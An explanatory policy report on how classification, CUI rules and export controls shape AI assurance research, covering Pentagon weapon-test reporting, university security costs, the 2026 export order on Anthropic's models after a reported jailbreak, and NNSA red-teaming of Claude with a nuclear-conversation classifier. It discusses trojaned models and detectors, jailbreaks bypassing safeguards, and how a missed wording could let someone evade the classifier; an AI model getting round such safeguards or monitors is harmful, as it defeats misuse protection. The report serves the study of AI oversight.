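Objections began before the leak. Senator Elizabeth Warren argued in her office's *Warren Urges Department of Defense to Submit Complete Annual Report on Weapons* (2022) that the Pentagon would abuse the restriction to hide failures in major programs. She found it "simply not credible" that DOT&E could no longer publish an unrestricted report after doing so for nearly 40 years. Four House Democrats asked the Pentagon to identify who had applied the label for each weapon, and why. Groups with a range of political views asked DOT&E, in the R Street Institute's *Coalition to Pentagon*, to return to writing only unclassified and classified versions of the report.

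The law's requirements were also in dispute. Pentagon lawyers had told O'Toole that DOT&E could meet its legal duty to produce an unclassified report with the CUI version alone, without publishing anything, because CUI is unclassified. He acknowledged that this was not really the spirit of the law, and presented the public version as an extra step.

DOT&E returned to a single public report in January 2023. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s annual weapon test report reverses classification, details major program challenges*, its new director, Nickolas Guertin, defended the earlier arrangement as a way to tell Congress and Pentagon staff more, but said the single report complied with "both the spirit and letter" of the law. He said his office had made the change in consultation with Congress. Inside Defense reported that Congress had also eventually passed a mandate.

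The public could learn much more about the Army's goggles from the new report. A year earlier, DOT&E had kept their performance out of the public report. This time it wrote that soldiers using their existing equipment had consistently outperformed soldiers wearing the goggles in a mid-2022 test. Most of the soldiers reported at least one physical problem, such as nausea or eyestrain. Publishing this could embarrass the Army and the manufacturer, Microsoft, but it also gave them a reason to fix the goggles before anyone wore them in combat.

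When the report had two versions, notes told readers that DOT&E had removed some of the material. But now that there is only one version, if testers leave a finding out, outsiders may see no sign of the omission.

### Testing AI with fewer testers

The 2021 report concerned weapons in general, so the dispute is only indirect evidence about how officials label AI test results. More recent public editions discuss AI largely as a problem testers need to prepare for. *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reported that DOT&E, in the edition released in January 2025, said testers lacked the right facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate weapons against emerging technologies such as AI. One goal in DOT&E's *Strategy Implementation Plan* is to adequately assess the "operational and ethical performance" of AI-enabled systems.

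DOT&E has also published a manual on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, *DoDM 5000.101* (Department of Defense, 2024), which the Pentagon cleared for public release. Civilian researchers can therefore study the testing procedures, even if they cannot see the results for a particular drone.

The latest edition, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), appeared in March 2026. In its introduction, DOT&E calls for better facilities to imitate enemy systems that use AI. It also calls for well-designed surveys of the people who operate AI-enabled equipment, which may be the only way to measure their workload and frustration. Elsewhere, DOT&E says the Pentagon must recruit and keep people with AI skills. These passages describe what testers need but contain no measurements that a safety researcher could check or reuse.

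DOT&E must do this work with a much smaller staff. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut functions that the law did not require or that duplicated other work. Authorized civilian positions fell from 126 to 30, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) that cites a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency.

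Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports GAO's finding that some of the remaining officers had to oversee more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. This is a particular concern for AI because DOT&E already considered testers' skills lacking in that area. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* reports that the number of programs under DOT&E oversight fell by 99. The staff cuts may not explain the whole reduction, since GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) mentions several factors behind DOT&E's decisions about the oversight list.

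DOT&E officials also told GAO that the services might use a faster purchasing route, the middle tier of acquisition, to avoid some tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of such programs. GAO also asked whether DOT&E needs more secure workspace to oversee classified programs.

CBS News reported that Robert Behler, who led DOT&E during the first Trump administration, had doubted that about 30 people could do all the required work, "especially the annual report". The office did produce the next report, but outsiders now have another reason to read it carefully. If a future edition does not mention a weakness in an AI system, testers may have looked and found none, left the finding out, or never examined the system.

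### Safeguards in a university laboratory

CUI can also reduce what civilians learn by making research too expensive for some universities. The contract clause DFARS 252.204-7012, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*, requires contractors to secure the computers on which they keep or use covered defense information, which is roughly the CUI involved in a contract. Unlike the disclosure clause, it does not require approval for papers.

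The main standard is NIST SP 800-171, which has 110 requirements. Contractors must, for example, limit who can log in, record activity on their systems and encrypt CUI when they send it over an open network. The clause also requires them to report cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours and to choose cloud services that meet a federal security standard. They must pass the clause on to subcontractors who will handle the information.

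The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program checks whether contractors have met such requirements. Level 1 has 15 requirements and covers federal contract information, which is nonpublic information that the government provides or receives under a contract. Level 2 covers CUI and uses the 110 requirements in the NIST standard. Level 3 adds protection for more sensitive work. A university cannot win a contract if it has not reached the level required in the solicitation.

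Fundamental research is usually exempt from these rules because its results are meant for publication, but the exemption does not cover CUI that turns up in such a project. COGR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification 2.0*, a guide from an association of research universities, quotes the Pentagon as saying that once it determines research is CUI, the safeguards "will apply regardless of whether the contractor's work is fundamental research".

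The Pentagon later clarified that research that might become CUI falls under CMMC only "once the data becomes CUI", according to EDUCAUSE Review's *DFARS Changes to Integrate CMMC Requirements Effective November 10* (2025). This gives universities some extra time, but they still have to choose between paying for a suitable computer system they may never need and risking not having one when the data arrives.

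Guidance from the Pentagon's Basic Research Office in August 2025 should make surprises less common. Like Carter's 2010 memo, it tells officials to settle early whether research is fundamental and discourages publication review of university work that qualifies. It also tells them to reconsider that decision only rarely.

The professor who studies trojan detection might run into this problem if the defense firm offers her images from the Army truck's camera. The images would let her test the detector on realistic data, but they are CUI. Level 2 applies to every device that processes, stores or transmits CUI, and to the equipment that protects those devices. If she used the images to train a model on the university's shared computing cluster, the cluster would have to meet the standard, even though most of its users have nothing to do with defense.

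She could use a separate system instead. If it cost $150,000 to set up and run, and her part of the contract were worth $200,000, the system would take up three quarters of the award. (These figures are invented. COGR gives no typical cost because it depends on factors such as the university's existing equipment and staff.) A university with ten such projects could split the cost among them, at $15,000 each, so the rule favors institutions that already do a lot of defense work.

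If she declines the images, she can still publish a paper using public data, but it will not show whether the detector works on the Army's images. If the contract requires her to use them, she may not bid at all. No official would have rejected a paper, so even complete records of publication requests would not reveal the loss. If she accepts the images, her project could lose its exemption from the disclosure clause.

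The argument for the safeguards is that an enemy can steal files as easily from a weakly protected laboratory as from a weakly protected company. A university that wants to work with unpublished weaknesses in military AI should be able to protect them. But the Pentagon's own officials have concluded that the CMMC program was too burdensome. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, says in Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* that the program was creating "prohibitive compliance costs", especially for small businesses.

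On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended CMMC's second phase, which would have begun on November 10 and required outside assessments for many contracts involving CUI. McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) explains that the suspension also covers the later phases, but that self-assessments and the safeguarding clause remain in force. The Pentagon told contracting officers to remove the suspended requirements from both existing and new contracts.

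The professor's university may therefore avoid paying for an outside assessment, but it still has to meet all 110 requirements if she accepts the images. It must assess itself every three years and affirm its compliance every year. Cummings (2026), in *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*, warns that relying more on self-assessment could also expose universities to lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which penalizes false claims for government money. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, asked the Pentagon to protect institutions that had documented good-faith efforts to comply.

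EDUCAUSE argued that universities often spend more on managing and documenting compliance than on the security measures. It also asked the Pentagon to stop officials from putting CUI requirements into contracts that don't involve CUI and are unlikely to produce it. Correcting that mistake would save universities money without exposing sensitive information.

Companies have complained about the labels too. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reported that the Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments on CMMC, and that its chief information officer's staff acknowledged that "inconsistent" CUI marking had caused difficulties. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force reviewing the program had outlined several short- and medium-term steps by late October.

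Respondents had recommended both clearer guidance on common types of data and mandatory portion marking, in which officials label each part of a document separately. Portion marking could also make publication easier. If officials marked only the paragraphs about the Army truck as CUI, the professor would not have to treat the whole test report as restricted and could see which parts she might ask to release.

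## Export controls on models, tools and technical knowledge

Even if the professor's university pays for a secure computer to hold the Army's camera images, she may not be able to show the images to every student in her group, because export rules may require a license for the foreign students. These rules also cover commercial AI that the Pentagon did not fund. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, withdraw two models it had released.

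### Two sets of rules

The State Department controls exports of military items, and of the technical data needed to design, build, operate, test or repair them, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of dual-use (civilian and military) items and most ordinary commercial ones under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Many items under the EAR need no license for most destinations. Whether an item needs one depends on what it is, where it is going, who will use it and for what purpose.

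Applying the general definitions to a trojan project gives these likely answers, which are inferences and not official rulings:

- A trojan detector for ordinary image classifiers would probably fall under the EAR. A version that the defense firm adapts to the Army's sign reader might fall under the ITAR.
- A trojaned model that reads street signs would probably fall under the EAR, while one built to pick out targets for a weapon would probably fall under the ITAR.
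- A test report on a military vision system would probably be ITAR technical data if it explained how the system works or fails. A sentence saying that the system had passed probably would not be.

According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), anyone unsure which rules apply can ask the State Department for a formal determination.

### The exclusions for open science

Unclassified technology and software are not subject to the EAR once they are publicly available without restrictions on further distribution. Posting them on an open website or presenting them at a conference that the interested public can attend is enough. The exclusion also covers a manuscript, data set or algorithm that a researcher sends to co-authors, editors or reviewers in any country, if the researcher intends it to become public on acceptance.

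Technology or software that arises during fundamental research is outside the EAR even before there is a paper, provided the researchers intend to publish it. BIS explains in its *Deemed Exports FAQs* that this holds even if no journal accepts the work. The EAR definition of fundamental research does not use the Pentagon's budget categories, so a company laboratory's project can meet it even when the source of funding puts the project outside the Pentagon's definition.

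The ITAR exclusions are narrower. *Public domain* (2022), a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, covers fundamental research only at accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States, and open conferences only if they are held in the country. It also covers public release in any form, but only after the responsible government agency approves. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* warns that even unpublished results of fundamental research may not count as public domain without such approval. A professor may therefore be unable to remove a finding about a military camera from ITAR control by posting the finding online.

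Research loses the fundamental research exclusion if its sponsor can veto publication, as guidance from the University of California confirms. Under the EAR, it keeps the exclusion even if the sponsor briefly delays a paper to protect a patent, or checks it for proprietary information that the sponsor supplied. The contract may also mention export laws or the government's right to classify the work without ending the exclusion.

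Work by staff at federally funded research centers can keep the exclusion even if the center reviews it before release, as long as the review is part of an appropriate system that the center or agency has set up. The Software Engineering Institute's researchers could therefore submit their trojan probes for release review without losing the exclusion.

The rules can also place a heavier legal burden on researchers who share results privately out of caution than on those who release them worldwide. Suppose a university team finds a strong new attack on image classifiers and decides to keep the code private. The code can then become subject to the EAR, and the team may need a license to show it to a foreign colleague. The team would not need a license to post the code publicly, which protects open science.

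### One laboratory before and after a veto

A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A student on a temporary visa counts as a foreign person, but a lawful permanent U.S. resident does not.

Suppose the professor starts in January with a grant that leaves her free to publish. She and a student from India write a trojan detector, which they plan to put online. The exclusion covers their source code from the first day, so the student can read and change all of it.

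In June, a defense firm offers to pay a researcher for a second version of her software if the firm can approve any publication about it, and she signs the contract. The following week, she shows the new source code on a screen to a student from India. Because the firm can now withhold approval, the code no longer counts as intended for publication, and showing it to him may be a deemed export to India. If the rules require a license to send that kind of technology to India, she needed one before she showed him the code.

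In November the firm approves the paper and code and drops its restrictions, so the work qualifies for the exclusion again. This probably would not excuse an unlicensed release in June. The professor also has reason to post the first version before she signs the firm's contract, because published code stays outside the EAR. The status of unposted code could depend on whether the firm's veto covers it.

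Oregon State University's *Fundamental Research Exclusion* warns that even an informal arrangement about foreign nationals on a project, made to satisfy a sponsor, can destroy the exclusion and expose both the researcher and the university to penalties.

The exclusion covers the results of fundamental research, but not controlled material that someone supplies for it. If the firm gives the professor controlled source code from the truck's vision system, that code stays controlled even if her project is completely open.

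The consequences also depend on what she wants to share:

- She can send the paper to foreign reviewers if she is free to publish it. While the firm has a veto, she cannot rely on that exclusion.
- Source code is the riskiest thing to show a foreign student, because the deemed-export rule names it explicitly.
- A compiled program, known as object code, is outside the deemed-export rule. The student could run a compiled detector in the laboratory without reading its source, but sending it to India could still be an export. The distinction helps less than it might seem to, since researchers usually share machine learning code in a readable form.
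- Weights are harder to place. In *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, giving someone a model's weights is described as probably a release of technology, because weights and architecture together make up the whole working model. Someone who only sends the model questions never sees its weights.

### Controls on model weights

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced controls on advanced chips and "certain closed" model weights, meaning weights that the developer keeps private (BIS, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*, 2025). The regulation, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, applied to the most powerful closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 computing operations.

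Models like those in the TrojAI program were far below this threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 9 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 8 × 10^23 operations, less than 1% of the threshold. The export rule would have mattered for assurance research on the leading companies' models, for instance if a company wanted to give a foreign laboratory the weights so the laboratory could look for hidden behaviors.

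The rule did not cover open weights, which anyone can download. Controlling them after release would have achieved little, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains that the rule stayed legally in effect until Commerce formally rescinded it, which it had not done a year later. GAO also concluded that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress.

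BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule with a new regulation that took effect on November 19, 2026, according to *Federal Register Watch* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) and *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026). If the repeal covered the whole rule, the special category for closed weights is gone. Those weights could still be controlled technology under the general rules, and BIS could still require a particular company to get a license.

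The November regulation also tightens controls on remote computing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a license requirement for advanced chips in data centers that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. In June, Commerce had declared that a person who sends a question to an AI model has received an export. The November requirement controls the use of chips and does not make that declaration.

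### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license for something it could previously export freely. As Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains, Anthropic needed a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

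Americans could formally still use the models, but Anthropic could not separate foreign from American users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

On June 26 Lutnick dropped the license requirement for listed organizations that wanted Mythos 5, for their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. According to DW, Anthropic had also agreed before the withdrawal to look for and address security problems proactively.

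### The government's reasons

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official said that another company had reported finding a jailbreak, a way around Mythos's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused a request to pause the release. The official said the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security.

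Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from an executive. He said the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did such assessments. S&P Global (2026) also reported that he said the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not have to, although the State, Defense and Energy departments normally review license applications.

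The security case for acting fast is reasonable. These models can reportedly find unknown software flaws and write working attacks, which Mayer Brown considers a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence. A public rulemaking could take months, and an enemy could use the models in the meantime.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* reports other, competing claims about the motive for the order. One is that Anthropic had angered the White House by sharing a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company. Another is that the order continued an existing dispute between the company and the administration.

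### Objections to the order

Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the demonstration it had reviewed revealed a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It warned that if the government recalled all developers' models over narrow jailbreaks, nearly all new releases would stop. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the finding. By its account, the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, so outsiders had little evidence for checking either side's claim.

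The order was also poorly suited to the problem. A jailbreak works for anyone who knows it, so a rule based on nationality would leave an American criminal free to use it. The rule would also exclude foreign programmers who used the models to repair software. AI Village, which runs public events where people attack AI models, made this point in *On Fable and Export Controls* about open-source developers, many of whom are not US citizens. It accepted that safeguards can fail, but described this as a limitation of all large language models.

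The main legal objection is that using a model does not release its technology. The Harvard Law Review essay compares such use to cloud computing, which BIS has treated as a service outside the EAR. BIS took a similar view of remote access to software in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress was considering a bill to extend the bureau's authority to remote access. The best counterargument is that some of a model's abilities can be transferred without its weights through distillation, in which someone asks the model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. But object code is outside the deemed-export rule even though people can sometimes reconstruct source code from it, so the mere possibility of distillation is a weak basis for treating every answer as an export.

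Commerce relied on a provision of a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and on a provision of the EAR that concerns military-intelligence users in specified countries. The second is an odd basis for a requirement covering every foreigner. Commerce apparently did not rely on the weights control in the letter, although that rule was still in effect. Using it would have meant enforcing a rule the department had called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

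Critics also objected to making policy by private letter. Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the letter "standardless". The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the order undermined the voluntary testing framework in the June executive order, because companies now knew what might happen if they refused a request. Kessler similarly told Congress that companies knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The Center concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but objects mainly to the secrecy and lack of limits. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, adds that the unpublished framework leaves it unclear which models are covered and whether companies may share them with foreign governments.

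### Effects on evaluators and on papers

The order came too late to interrupt the testing before Fable 5's launch. Anthropic said that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organizations had helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours. After June 12, anyone testing the models through an ordinary customer account lost access because Anthropic had removed it for all users.

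Other effects on outside evaluators are a matter of inference. Under the letter's terms, the British institute would have needed a license for further tests, because a foreign organization counts as a foreign person. An American laboratory would also have needed one, at least for its foreign employees. The June 26 exemption probably helped few evaluators, since Anthropic described the approved organizations as ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. A study that needed repeated measurements of Fable 5 could have had a gap of almost three weeks.

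The order may also have changed what evaluators and developers want to disclose. If officials withdraw a model after hearing about a jailbreak, the developer has a reason to restrict outside testing or ask testers to keep quiet, but it also has a reason to test more thoroughly before release. The public record of this episode does not show which effect was stronger.

The order restricted access to models, and Commerce stopped enforcing the weights control before companies had to comply, so neither is a documented case of export rules stopping an AI assurance paper. Outsiders would have trouble finding such a case because the government generally keeps license applications confidential. A professor might also remove a foreign student from a project, or leave the code out of a paper, without applying for a license. Under the EAR, researchers who are free to publish can usually avoid the restrictions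 by making everything public, so the rules probably affect who can work on restricted projects more than they affect papers from open ones.

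## Classified nuclear-knowledge tests of Claude

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains US nuclear weapons, has examined whether Claude could help someone build one. It had been doing so for about two years when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 over a different danger. The NNSA's detailed findings are secret, but the work also produced a classifier, a program that flags worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. Anthropic runs it on its public service.

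### Testing in a top secret environment

NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The agency planned to continue with the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet until February 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The setting mattered because a weapons expert's questions can reveal sensitive information even if the model answers them badly.

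In its fiscal 2026 budget request, the Department of Energy (2025) warned that adversaries could use AI to "lower the barriers to proliferation", though it also expected AI to help the United States detect such efforts. According to the department's *AI* web page, NNSA leads the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risks, while other agencies test for other dangers. NNSA planned to test other models besides Claude. In the previous year's budget, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, it sought money to red-team "a wide range of open‐source and industry" AI systems.

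### Why a correct answer can be secret

Most information becomes classified only when an official decides that it should be, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts some nuclear information automatically. Its category of Restricted Data covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. Data stays in the category until the government removes it.

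Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that under the "born secret" doctrine, information can be Restricted Data no matter who produced it or whether they had seen any secrets. A model's answer could therefore be Restricted Data even if the model had pieced it together from public sources. Their main precedent is a 1979 case in which a judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had researched without access to classified documents. The government later dropped the case and the magazine published the article, so no higher court settled whether the doctrine is constitutional.

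Under the Energy Department's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), new information that fits the definition is presumed classified until the department's director of classification decides. The director must consider whether experts already know the information, whether it would help terrorists or hostile states, and whether the public would benefit from its release. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the director cannot classify it. Only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy can decide whether to classify information that private parties generate without a government contract. They must do so in writing, and the department must announce in the Federal Register that a decision was made.

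A chatbot's answer to an ordinary customer would probably fall under the rule for private information. The NNSA tests are a clearer case for secrecy because government experts asked the questions in a secure environment. Officials would probably treat the answers as government information and presume that any weapons data in them was classified.

Publishing the grades would be dangerous too. Suppose a model gave five conflicting accounts of the same technical point, all taken from public websites, and an NNSA expert marked the fourth one correct. A reader would learn which account to trust. The regulations forbid people with access to Restricted Data from confirming the accuracy of such material in the open literature, and publishing graded answers would do that. So if a civilian researcher published her own nuclear test of Claude, the people best able to grade it could not tell her whether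 the dangerous answers were right.

The rules prohibit automatic declassification of documents that contain Restricted Data, so the 25-year schedule that applies to many other classified records does not cover these test records. A leak would not automatically declassify them either.

However, officials presume that basic science and most information on civilian power reactors are unclassified, and the rules bar them from classifying anything to prevent embarrassment. A general statement that Claude had given testers little help, or a lot, would reveal far less than graded answers, but NNSA does not appear to have published such a statement. There is a security argument for withholding even that, since an adversary could use it to choose which company's model to try.

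### Building the classifier

Anthropic described the classifier in August 2025. After a year of tests, NNSA gave the company a list of indicators that distinguish conversations about developing nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the indicators with Anthropic's team. Anthropic did not publish the list or specify its classification level, so it is unclear whether someone without a clearance could read it.

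Anthropic's staff used the indicators to build the classifier, which works somewhat like a spam filter. They then had to test it, but neither side could show the other its best evidence because NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations.

Anthropic and NNSA tested the classifier on invented conversations. Starting from examples that NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated hundreds of test prompts, some worrying and some harmless, and gave each an expected label. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier in response to NNSA's comments, and they repeated the process.

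With this method, NNSA could tell Anthropic that a harmless-looking prompt should be flagged, and Anthropic could change the classifier without learning the secret that made the prompt worrying. The method's weakness is that both sides tested the classifier on conversations they had made up.

### What the accuracy figures mean

Anthropic reported that in preliminary testing the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) made clear that the remaining 5.2% of harmful prompts were misses rather than false alarms. NNSA checked the labels but does not appear to have published the figures itself.

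The makeup of the test can also be calculated from the three numbers. Every mistake was a missed harmful prompt, and the misses were 5.2% of the harmful prompts but 3.8% of all prompts. Dividing 3.8 by 5.2 gives 0.73, so almost three quarters of the prompts were harmful. In a set of 300, about 220 prompts would be harmful and 80 harmless, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the harmful ones.

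Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of such conversations would have a 45% chance of flagging none of the 80. As with rare trojans, even that error rate could make most alarms false in real use, because harmless conversations vastly outnumber harmful ones.

The detection rate is also hard to interpret because it doesn't show whether the classifier misses conversations at random. If it does, someone who has three worrying conversations has about one chance in 7,000 of escaping notice in all of them. But if the classifier misses a particular way of asking, a person who discovers that wording could escape notice every time. Anthropic did not say which kinds of prompts the classifier had missed, and publishing them would show people how to evade it.

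Anthropic also did not say whether the final figures came from new prompts or from ones it had already used to improve the classifier. The figures could be too high unless it held back some prompts for testing, as TrojAI's testers did with their holdout set.

By August 2025 Anthropic was running the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experiment. The classifier had produced no false positives on invented conversations in the laboratory, but it produced some on real conversations, which were messier. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about current affairs. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, had more context and correctly identified these as harmless.

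As evidence that the classifier catches real danger, Anthropic reported that it had flagged harmful prompts from the company's red team, whose members did not know the classifier was running. This is better than a test on prompts written for the classifier, because the red team had no reason to imitate such prompts. But the red team members were employees simulating misuse. Anthropic did not report catching an outsider who was trying to build a weapon, and it gave no error rates for real traffic.

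### The offer to other companies

Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for companies that build frontier models, so that any developer could work with NNSA on something similar. In the longer technical account, Anthropic said it was making "these resources available" to other leading AI companies. It did not specify whether these included the classifier, NNSA's indicators or only a description of the method. A company that received only the method would need its own arrangement with NNSA.

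No other company appears to have announced that it uses the classifier or has built one from the same indicators. This is weak evidence that none has done so, because companies often do not disclose how they detect misuse. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, a page on its joint work, lists news coverage of the classifier but does not mention adoption. The group releases material from this work only after experts have reviewed it.

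The classifier would be of little use for open-weight models. A company can monitor conversations on its own computers, but someone who downloads a model can run it without the filter. Zhang and Henderson argue that an open model's weights might be born secret if people could extract weapons information from them. If a developer keeps a model private and filters it effectively, only the model's answers might be born secret. On this reading, a good filter could help a company stay within the law as well as prevent harm, and developers of open models would have no equivalent protection.

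Zhang and Henderson also object that these arrangements are private. They argue that "backchannel conversations" with officials may work for a few large companies, but smaller developers need a clear way to get their models tested. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds for when a model raises concerns about nuclear secrets, and guidance on how to evaluate such a model. Developers could follow these without the public learning what nuclear information any model can produce.

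### Whether outsiders can check the claims

Claude users benefit from the classifier even though the NNSA findings behind it were not released. Researchers, however, cannot use the classifier to infer how dangerous Claude was, because Anthropic might have built the same one if Claude had given the testers serious help, or if it had given them almost none and the company was preparing for future models.

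The main objection to the arrangement is that nobody outside it can check how large the risk is or how much the classifier reduces it. A company has commercial reasons to present its models as powerful and its safeguards as effective, and an agency that warns of a new danger may get more money to study it. Even a classifier that recognizes worrying questions perfectly prevents little harm if Claude's answers would not have helped.

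Anthropic says nuclear risks are hard for a private company to evaluate alone because the relevant knowledge is so sensitive. NNSA's experts had that knowledge, tested the models themselves and checked the classifier's labels. The Frontier Model Forum adds that publications on this subject can create both "information and attention hazards", meaning they may give people dangerous knowledge or make them notice a possibility they had overlooked.

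This is a good reason to keep the questions, answers and harmful prompts secret. NNSA's involvement also makes the results more credible than a company's word alone, since the agency does not sell Claude and can recognize a dangerous answer. But NNSA helped build the classifier, so it was not an independent judge, and agreement on labels does not test whether someone could evade the filter.

The case for secrecy is weaker for the harmless prompts. Anthropic could publish the test questions about medical isotopes or reactor safety, perhaps leaving out any that came close to sensitive information. Independent researchers could then judge whether the questions were varied enough and write harder ones, and Anthropic could report how often the classifier flagged them. For the dangerous prompts, the government could ask cleared experts who had not worked on the project to repeat the test with new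 prompts and publish only their overall verdict. Outsiders would still have to trust those experts, but would no longer have to rely on the people who built the classifier.

### After the 2026 dispute

The partnership became uncertain on February 27, 2026, when the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to the Associated Press' *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). The Pentagon had demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that it had asked for two exceptions: mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

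The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 4. According to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026), this barred the department and its contractors from using the company's products in their operations. NNSA belongs to the Energy Department, so the president's order affected it more directly than the Pentagon's designation did. Claude was already widely used there. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported that it was available throughout Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons and employs nearly 10,000 people.

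The latest public statement about the arrangement appears to be from March 6. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that, according to an NNSA spokesperson, the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of its technology. The spokesperson did not say whether testing a model for dangers counted as using it. Trump had given agencies six months to phase out the technology. That period ended in late August, but neither side seems to have announced whether the nuclear tests continued.

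Other agencies' experience is inconclusive. The Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the finding in June, so some joint testing had gone ahead despite the dispute. The same day, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the National Security Agency could no longer use the newest version.

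Anthropic can keep running the classifier without NNSA because it runs on the company's own systems, but updating it is harder. Public accounts of the NNSA tests name only Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, and Anthropic has since released far more capable models. If the tests have stopped, the company may be monitoring conversations with its new models using indicators from tests of much older ones.

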